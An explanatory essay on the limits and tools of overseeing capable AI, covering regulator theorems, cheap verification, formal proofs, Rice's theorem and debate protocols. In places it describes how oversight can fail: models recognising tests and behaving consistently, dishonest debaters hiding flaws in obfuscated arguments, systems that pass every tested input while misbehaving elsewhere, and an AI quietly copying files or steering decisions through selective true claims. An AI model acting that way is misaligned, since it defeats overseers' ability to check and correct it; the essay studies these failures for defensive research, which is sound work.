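The 2025 essay *Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?* applies the theorem to evaluations, which are developers' tests of what an AI can do and how it tends to behave. It treats the evaluator as a regulator that should produce "pass" when the AI and its test environment together have some desired property, and "fail" otherwise. The essay argues that the evaluator seems to need an increasingly complex model as AI systems take on more complex work.

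Some tests have developed in this way. Testing two-digit addition requires only an answer key, while testing software engineering requires a realistic codebase and working developer tools. To test properties of the AI itself, such as honesty, the evaluator also needs assumptions about how the AI turns beliefs into actions. A model that lies during a test may intend to deceive, or it may have recognised the test and concluded that it was supposed to lie.

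A commenter on the essay questions whether the theorem is relevant here, because hidden properties are hard to measure in every science. The usual solution is to measure only simple things and validate the measurements extensively. Psychologists face the same problem when a person lies in an experiment, and they address it with more experiments. An evaluator can change the wording and setting to see whether the result holds, check whether the model understands that its behaviour is deceptive, or offer an incentive that would change its behaviour only if the deception were intentional. The commenter expects many such tests to prove fragile, which would force researchers to make weaker claims, but is more optimistic about tests of ability because many skills are easy to verify.

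The reply is right about the theorem. A "pass" or "fail" verdict can be a function of a very complex state without resembling it. A test of whether a program sorts a list correctly doesn't need to change when a more capable model writes the program. But the essay is right that some properties have no such simple test. Extensive validation also becomes less convincing if the model can recognise the validation experiments and behave consistently across them.

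### What the theorems establish about oversight

The theorems set firm limits on what an overseer can do with a given view of the system. Suppose one in ten messages in Janssen's scenario is a leak, and the log looks the same either way. No overseer who relies on the log can have an error rate below 10%, and the only way to reach 10% is to approve every message and miss every leak. A more intelligent overseer would do no better, but one who could trace where the information came from might.

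The theorems also show that how much information an overseer needs depends on the task. Choosing the right one of a thousand equally likely repairs requires about 10 bits of information about the fault. A veto can require almost none if rejecting good work along with bad is acceptable.

The theorems of Ashby, Conant, Touchette and Lloyd contain no term for the capability of the regulated system. Greater capability can matter indirectly, if it lets a system act in more ways, hide more from its overseer or produce work that takes longer to check. How much it does so depends on the system, the job and the overseer's tools. The theorems don't prove that oversight must fail. A proof would have to show that no feasible combination of people, tools and restrictions could distinguish harmful behaviour from acceptable behaviour in time to stop it.

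## Can checking be easier than doing?

A checker can sometimes be sure that an answer is right without being able to find it. The number 8051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by dividing by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The checker doesn't need to trust whoever or whatever found the factors, because wrong factors would give the wrong product. For numbers with hundreds of digits, the difference in effort is so large that much of the internet's encryption has depended on it.

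A mathematician who has to read a 300-page proof line by line has no shortcut for checking it. Whether an overseer has one depends on the kind of work, and sometimes on what evidence the AI system supplies with its answer.

### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers. The obvious way to multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns is to combine each row of the first with each column of the second. Each combination takes n multiplications and gives one entry of the product. The product has n² entries, so this method takes n³ multiplications.

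Faster methods share work between entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts how Volker Strassen reached about n^2.81 operations in 1969 and later researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the limit to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit version. In November OpenAI proved that no method has a lower exponent. Multiplying very large matrices therefore takes about n^2.25 operations.

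Checking a product takes only about n², using a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. To check whether A × B = C:

1. Choose a list r of n random bits, each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two results differ.

Multiplying a matrix by a single list takes at most n² multiplications, so the whole check takes at most 3n².

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a system reports 51 instead of 50. If r is (1, 1), step 2 gives (41, 93) and step 3 gives (41, 94), so the checker rejects the answer. If r is (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43), so the checker accepts the wrong answer. The error is in the second column, so the checker catches it whenever the second bit of r is 1.

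If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Row i of D × r is that entry times the j-th bit of r, plus terms that don't depend on that bit. Changing the bit changes the total, so at most one of its two values can make the total zero. Each round therefore catches a wrong product at least half the time, and 20 independent rounds miss it less than once in a million.

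Recomputing a few random entries would work far less well. If n is 10,000, a single wrong entry is one in 100 million. Each round of Freivalds' check finds it half the time because it adds up a random half of the entries in every row. But the system must commit to its answer before it has access to r. With 2 × 2 matrices, for example, if the system had r = (1, 0) in advance, it could put errors in the second column and the check would miss them.

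The ratio of the work of doing to the work of checking grows as n^2.25 / n² = n^0.25. If the exponent for doing had turned out to be 2, this gap might have disappeared. The ratio rises slowly, reaching about 10 when n is 10,000 and 100 when n is 100 million, if you ignore constant factors. The gap is wider for the methods people use in practice. When n is 10,000, the obvious method takes a trillion multiplications, while 20 rounds of checking take at most 6 billion.

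### Certificates and questions

Freivalds' check needs only the answer, but some other answers are easy to check only when evidence comes with them. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every true "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether a route through 50 cities can be shorter than 3,000 kilometres. If the answer is yes, such a route is the certificate, and a computer can check it by adding up the distances. Most researchers think that finding certificates can be fundamentally harder than checking them, but nobody has proved it (this is the P versus NP problem).

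A "no" is harder to check. To show that every route is too long, a system seems to have to rule out all of them, and no known type of short certificate always works. Safety claims often have this form. The claim that a program never crashes, for example, covers every possible input, and a single input that crashes the program disproves it.

Interactive proofs replace the certificate with questions. Suppose a colour-blind person has two socks that look the same to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The person hides the socks, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The friend can answer correctly every time if the colours differ, but has to guess if they don't, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person can be almost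 certain that the colours differ, even though they can't see the difference.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that a quick checker can verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, provided the checker can question an untrustworthy prover with unlimited computing power. This holds even if solving the problem would take an astronomical amount of time, and it includes showing that no short route exists. But the prover may need far more computing power than any real system has. Debate between two AI systems is a form of interactive proof with competing provers.

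### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof is also a certificate, though people may need months to check one. Formal verification gives this job to a computer. The statement and proof are written in a language such as Lean or Rocq, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows a fixed rule. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI is well suited to writing these proofs, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

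In 2026 AI systems began to produce such proofs for major results. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its AI system Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. The proof has about 13 million lines and, according to a technical report from Anthropic, contains 29,511 theorems. Because a computer checks the proof, people can know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true without reading all of it.

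Other AI proofs settled open questions. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes the announcement in which OpenAI explains that the model also wrote a Lean proof for each of its ten results. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's internal model proved in September that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can predict infinite speeds, and this proof also passed the check in Lean.

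Experts can now trust a result before they understand it. OpenAI solved a problem in quantum computing by continuing from where a paper by Henry Yuen left off. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that the proof was correct because it had reportedly been formalised in Lean, but he expected to need time to digest it. Results without such a check are less secure. Maier notes that in October OpenAI withdrew three unformalised manuscripts after someone found a sign error.

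The same approach works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which Claude wrote in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the tested programs exit normally on *every* input under 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could never cover them all. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq and that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

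### What people still have to check

The kernel establishes only that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, name two questions it can't answer: whether the formal model matches the real system, and whether the theorem expresses what people want. For the 123 libraries, people have to check:

- **The property.** The proofs cover crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. A library that calmly returns a wrong answer could still pass, unless an assertion tests for that error.
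- **The scope.** The proofs cover 239 entry points, on inputs under 64 MB, in programs that run as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory.
- **The model of the machine.** The proofs rely on a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor and of how Linux behaves. If the description is wrong, a real program may crash anyway.
- **The checker.** A bug in Rocq's kernel could let a false proof through.

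Keles (2026) warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a mistake in any of these parts can undo the proof, and wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" without naming the properties that were proved. But it is possible to reduce the number of parts that must be trusted. Anthropic and Theorem proved their results about the compiled programs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translated the source code.

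The checker is probably the easiest part to double-check. Maier describes Comparator, a tool that confirms that a Lean proof establishes exactly a given statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes rebuilding the proof of the matrix multiplication result and running it through two separate checkers.

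The statement needs human judgement. Maier found the statement for matrix multiplication short and clear, but noticed that it covers only methods that don't use division, while OpenAI's paper allows division. The difference matters little, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields. But noticing it and judging its importance required knowledge of the subject.

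A small slip in stating a deep theorem can make it trivial, and Lean will accept a proof of either version. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that every continuous function on a certain kind of set reaches a maximum. The faithful version states that some x in the set has a value at least as high as every y. Swapping "some x" and "every y" gives "for every y, some x has a value at least as high", which is true of any function because x can be y itself.

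AI translators make mistakes of this kind, sometimes in ways that hide errors. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) altered correct steps of mathematical reasoning to make them false, then had eight AI systems translate both versions into Lean. A faithful translation of a false step should also be false. One false step was "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", where the right answer is 45. Kimina, a specialised translator, declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated claim was true only because its condition could never hold.

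All four specialised translators often turned false steps into provable ones, and the ones that were better at translating correct steps did this more often. The four general-purpose models did it significantly less. An overseer who used a specialised translator to look for errors in an AI's reasoning could therefore get a valid proof of a step that was wrong.

A formal model of a piece of software can pass its checks without matching the software. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm Etcd uses, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code.

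Even so, formal verification makes checking much easier. A person has to check a one-page statement rather than 13 million lines of proof, and can do so without matching the AI's ability to find proofs.

### No procedure can judge every program

Each of the proofs for the 123 libraries concerns particular programs. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. The result applies to what programs do rather than how their code looks.

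The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Now suppose a procedure could always decide whether a program will delete your files. Given any program M and input w, you could write a new program that does two things:

1. It runs M on w in isolation, so that M itself can't delete anything.
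2. If M stops, it deletes your files.

The new program deletes your files exactly when M stops on w. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, use the same construction but replace deleted files with harm to humans. They argue that a superintelligence could in principle run any program, so a containment procedure that always recognised harm in advance would have to solve the halting problem. They add that, for similar reasons, no procedure can decide in general whether a machine is superintelligent.

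These results rule out any procedure that always finishes and gives the correct answer for every program. They don't show that any particular AI system is impossible to verify, or that no procedure can be right about the systems people build.

### Who checks the checker?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. The proof applies the theorem to the property "the next rewrite leaves this program's safety status unchanged". If rewriting can turn a safe program into an unsafe one, then under mild conditions no procedure can decide for every program whether it has this property.

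Gumbau Mezquita then argues that a second AI can't solve the problem. A supervisor weaker than the system can monitor only part of its behaviour, so the system can misbehave in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to represent everything the system might do must itself be a general AI, so it needs its own supervisor. Adding more supervisors always leaves an unchecked one at the top. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that scalable oversight has "no safe interior" between supervisors that are too weak and supervisors that are too strong.

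It doesn't follow that a supervisor that is "strong enough" must be "a general AI". The argument shows at most that the supervisor must be Turing-complete, meaning it can in principle run any program. Ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete, and nobody considers them general AI. The regress also depends on every supervisor rewriting itself. Lean's kernel doesn't, so people can study one fixed version for years and build independent implementations to compare with it.

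The argument about weak supervisors is better. For any supervisor that observes a system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs, the paper constructs a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. The same construction works after every rewrite, so passing every test at every stage guarantees nothing about the untested inputs. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone. But the supervisor in this argument judges only by observed behaviour, while Claude's proofs about the libraries are based on the program's code and cover inputs that nobody has tried.

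A system can keep changing and still have a lasting certificate, so the paper's claim that it must first stop changing is too strong. Suppose a payment agent rewrites its code every night, but every payment passes through a final step that caps it at £100, and the agent can't edit that step. No payment will exceed £100, however the rest of the code changes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the rewriting can avoid the theorem, but points out that it also takes away some of the system's ability to improve itself.

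Checking a safety property can also take an unmanageable number of steps in the worst case, even for one fixed, finite system. The paper compares this to working through every position in chess. But it formalizes the claim using the same class of problems that Shamir's theorem covers, so the limit applies to a checker working alone. A powerful enough system could help the checker verify the system's answers.

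### Refusing whatever can't be verified

An overseer can demand a proof that a program is safe and reject any program that comes without one. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because the overseer doesn't have to classify every program correctly and may reject safe ones. For example, a rule might accept only programs that repeat steps solely through loops with a fixed maximum number of rounds. Every program it accepts will eventually stop, though it also rejects many others that would have stopped.

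This approach checks the AI's output rather than the AI itself. The proofs about the libraries hold whatever Claude's motives were, even though nobody has proved that Claude is safe. But a proof about the output doesn't cover anything else the AI did while producing it. For example, an AI that returns a correct factorisation may also have copied files from the computer it was using.

Refusal also means losing useful work. In the project with Theorem, Claude couldn't prove every program, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the unproved ones. An overseer who insisted on proof would have to do without these programs, even if they were safe. Gumbau Mezquita describes similar losses for AI systems that must prove each action safe before taking it. They can't take a safe action if its proof is too long for the checker, and they have to stop and wait for a new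 verdict each time they rewrite themselves, because until then they have no valid certificate.

People can also choose systems that are easier to check, such as an agent with a fixed monitor around it, but the agent then can't do anything the monitor can't assess. A company that accepts these delays and limits may lose customers to one that doesn't, so whether overseers can keep refusing depends on rules and incentives as well as mathematics.

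### Work without a formal specification

Even software rarely has a complete specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break a program's implicit rules but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an online shop's software can pay the same refund twice without crashing. Someone has to know the rule against duplicate refunds and write it down before anyone can prove that the software follows it.

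For some work, nobody could write down a rule for judging the result. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define what the engine must do, but they can't write a formula for a good seat.

Strategy, advice and research direction are even harder to specify formally. Suppose a company asks an AI whether to expand into Brazil or Indonesia. People can check the arithmetic in its plan and whether the sources support the figures. But Lean can't check the claim that Brazil is the better choice, and the company will see the results of only the option it picks. The same problem arises when an AI recommends which safety problem researchers should work on next, because a neglected direction produces no results to compare. In both cases, the AI could lead people to the wrong decision by its choice of which claims to include, even if every claim they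 can check is true.

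## Can a weaker judge decide a debate between stronger systems?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose work people can't judge directly. Two systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, and only the winner gets a reward, so each has a reason to look hard for what the other left out. This can help with questions a proof checker can't settle, such as whether a company should choose Brazil or Indonesia.

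### How a debate works

The basic game has five steps:

1. Two agents, usually copies of the same model, receive a question.
2. Each agent gives an answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most useful true things.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so neither profits from letting the other's mistakes pass.

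Once training has worked, users can ask for an answer and skip the debate. Developers can also save human time by training a reward model to predict the judge's verdicts.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One agent writes a large change to a program, and a second agent reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first agent traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a library, and the first agent cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge now only has to look up a version number rather than understand the whole change.

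Debate works only if the judge can trust the evidence that settles it. If the agents could forge the version number, the debate would be useless. As Irving and colleagues put it, two agents can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin.

The judge can also decide too soon. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge may prefer Bali, switch to Alaska when Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and switch back when Bob mentions an express passport service that takes two weeks. A debate should therefore continue until one agent expects that nothing it could say would change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure.

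### A small argument tree

Irving and colleagues also use the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. The correct number is six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice must split her total into a count for each half of the range. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and Alice splits that count the same way.

| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Alice's claim | How Alice splits it |
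|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

The judge confirms that each split adds up, then checks whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have put her false claim elsewhere, but a false total always leaves Bob at least one false half to attack. If she had started with six and told the truth throughout, her claim would have held for every number Bob could lead her to.

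The full tree has 16 leaves, and the debate follows a single path to one of them. For the numbers up to a million, the path would have only 20 splits. The judge has little to do because Bob chooses the path, so Bob has to know which half is wrong at each split.

### What a judge could settle in theory

To work out how far this could go, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time, the same limit that applies to checking a certificate in NP. They assume the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the table, q is the question, ∃x means "Alice can find a statement x" and ∀y means "whatever Bob replies".

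| Who speaks | When Alice's side wins | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) | P: the judge can find the answer alone |
| Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP: the judge can check a certificate |
| Alice, then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P: one level above NP |
| Alice and Bob in turn, for a polynomial number of rounds | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Shamir's interactive proofs, which use a single prover, also reach this class. Computer scientists already knew that any problem in PSPACE can be written in the form shown in the last row. Irving and colleagues prove their result by treating each ∃ as a move by Alice and each ∀ as a move by Bob.

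So few rounds are enough because each one halves the part of the computation in dispute. A computer with 100 bits of memory can be in at most 2¹⁰⁰ different states, so unless it gets stuck in a loop, it finishes within 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Alice states the result and what the memory held halfway through. If her result is wrong, she has made a false claim about at least one half of the computation. Bob picks a half with a false claim, and Alice states what the memory held at its midpoint. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

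Alice and Bob, however, have to know what the memory held after 2⁹⁹ steps, and no real system could work that out for every such computation. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested in each setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small test with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of handwritten digits when it saw only six pixels of each, and 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. Unlike debaters who argue in words, these agents couldn't invent a pixel or hide a mistake in a long chain of reasoning.

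### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

People found a way to hide such mistakes. Irving described it in June 2026 to Tom Reed of the podcast 80,000 Hours. At OpenAI, Irving had hired Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people about physics problems, with judges who didn't know the answers. Barnes fixed one weakness in the rules after another until she found one she couldn't fix. A dishonest debater would give a complicated, plausible argument containing a flaw that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could only say that something was probably wrong, and the dishonest one could answer that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

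Researchers call an argument obfuscated when it contains an error that the opposing debater can't locate. The judge can't side with a debater just for saying there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the problem with an example from Barnes. Let x be the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that x is prime anyway. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Bob knows this, but he can't tell which one without knowing roughly where the factor is. If he guesses, he has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the right range. Alice then splits the range he chose into ten, and so on. After six rounds,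 the chance that he has chosen the right range every time is one in a million.

In the 2018 theory, Bob would calculate the factor. The failure appears when the debaters have limited computing power, even if they have far more than the judge. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the same problem could affect any scalable oversight method once systems are too capable for people to supervise reliably, because a system may be good at finding evidence for a false claim but bad at finding evidence against it.

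### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to stop the debaters from leaving out steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. They can also verify AI systems that behave partly at random, which the 2018 method for checking a computation could not.

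The debaters have to write out a complete argument that people could judge, although the judge doesn't have to read all of it. In the software example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, answering any plausible criticism in advance. This rules out problems for which writing the full argument is impractical, even if the debaters could defend any single part of it on request.

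### Putting probabilities on the claims

Prover–estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, keeps the short path through the tree. Alice, the prover, still breaks the problem into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She gains the size of his error if she is right and loses it if she is wrong. The debate then moves to the claim she picked, and in the last round human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

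In the factoring example, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor, and that exactly one of them does contain one. Suppose Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low, and the judge could settle the matter immediately. Nine times out of ten she would gain 0.1, and one time in ten she would lose 0.9:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice can't gain an advantage because she knows no more than Bob about where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob can find probabilities that she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. He needs more computing power than Alice, but the proof limits how many times more. That limit includes the term 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims in each split. The term is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten, so in practice each split has to be small.

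Bob could also defeat a sound argument by casting a little doubt on each of its claims, so the protocol works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before her claim failed, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, her claim has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. In a chain of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, so the same doubt about each step could leave the conclusion with a 50% chance of being wrong.

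The main theorem has two parts:

- An honest prover who knows the answer to every claim and has a stable argument can win against any estimator. If the argument breaks claims down through d levels, the prover's average reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.
- An honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This holds even for obfuscated and unstable arguments.

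With three levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/256 when ρ is 4 but only 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. The estimator must keep its errors below this reward, and the bound on its computation grows with the square of the precision it needs. The less stable argument, with a ρ of 10, could therefore need about 1,500 times as much computation.

The protocol may reject a true answer if every argument for it depends on many imprecise judgements all being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safe way to fail, since people should be suspicious of conclusions reached that way. But it still excludes some good work, because long chains of reasoning are common in mathematics and engineering, and a system can't always find a sturdier argument for the same conclusion.

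An earlier preprint of the theory defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found and fixed the error.

In comments on the forum LessWrong, Irving writes that besides stability, the result still requires that Alice know how to answer the claims she makes and that the two debaters be similar. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to argue in ways that Bob can't defend against. Copies of one model meet the similarity condition fairly well, but a trusted older model checking a newer one may not.

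*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) argues that debate would solve outer alignment if it were combined with good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that training explores enough of the possible strategies. Outer alignment is the problem of giving a system a training objective that matches what people want. Irving, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours a year later that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. Prover–estimator debate is therefore best read as a solution for one class of arguments, and nobody knows how much important work falls into that class.

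### Does debate help a judge who can see everything?

Early experiments mostly used questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read in full. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help judges, but Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate improved judges' accuracy. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attributed the difference to longer debates, judges who could ask questions, and a larger gap between the debaters and the judge, who couldn't see the story at all. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in the same kind of setting.

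In these experiments the debaters could quote passages the judge had never seen, so some of the benefit may have come from supplying missing evidence, which is easier than helping a judge assess evidence that is already there. In 2024, when Kenton and colleagues gave weak judges all the information, debate helped much less, and sometimes not at all.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate does help. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic. The score averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies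 incorrect ones, so a judge that accepts everything does badly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
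| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

A wider gap in problem-solving ability didn't reliably make debate more useful. The programming pair with the widest gap gained nothing. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the critic's disagreement as an opinion without testing it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

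Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairs, so training on the judges' verdicts would reinforce fewer mistakes.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, which is useful for anyone who wants a simple way to review code. But this also means the experiment barely tested the 2018 idea, which relies on following a disagreement down through many rounds.

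### Judges who already believe something

The theory also assumes that the judge can settle the last disputed step correctly. Human judges start with opinions, and confirmation bias leads them to favour evidence that supports those opinions. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues compared human and AI judges who began with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about the subject of a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues built on that design in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They gave each human judge only one debate, so that earlier debates could not influence the judge's decision.

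The study covered ten little-known subjects in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, and balanced the judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the subject. For example, someone who thought that supersonic airliners had never existed would probably misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. The study collected 507 human judgements across all conditions.

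| What the human judges received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One AI arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first and last rows were statistically significant. But guessing at random would give 50%, so a group that starts at 41.3% would improve to 50% if the debate merely confused everyone into guessing. Just over half of the gain in the first row could therefore have occurred without any insight. The result is encouraging, but an overseer who is right 58% of the time is a poor safeguard.

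Judges were more accurate when they were more confident. In the pooled debate and group-discussion data, they were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, which they did in only 28% of judgements. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy, but combining their separate votes was more accurate than relying on a typical single judge. A company could therefore collect independent verdicts and send the uncertain cases to someone with more time or expertise.

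AI judges responded less consistently. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after a debate, while that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also told some judges in advance to hold a true or a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when its assigned belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. This looks like confirmation bias, although a model told what to believe may simply be following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also assigned a false belief, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

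Adding more AI judges of the same kind didn't help. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Copies probably share many weaknesses, so a vote among them protects against mistakes much less than a vote among the same number of independent judges would.

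Irving treats bias and obfuscation as separate problems. Even if people could examine every branch of the argument tree, systematic bias in their judgements could lead them to the wrong answer, and a debate that perfectly imitated their examination would be wrong too. He is especially concerned about AI systems that do safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety method will work. Some protocols may tolerate certain kinds of systematic error, but better rules for the debaters can't correct every bias in the judge.

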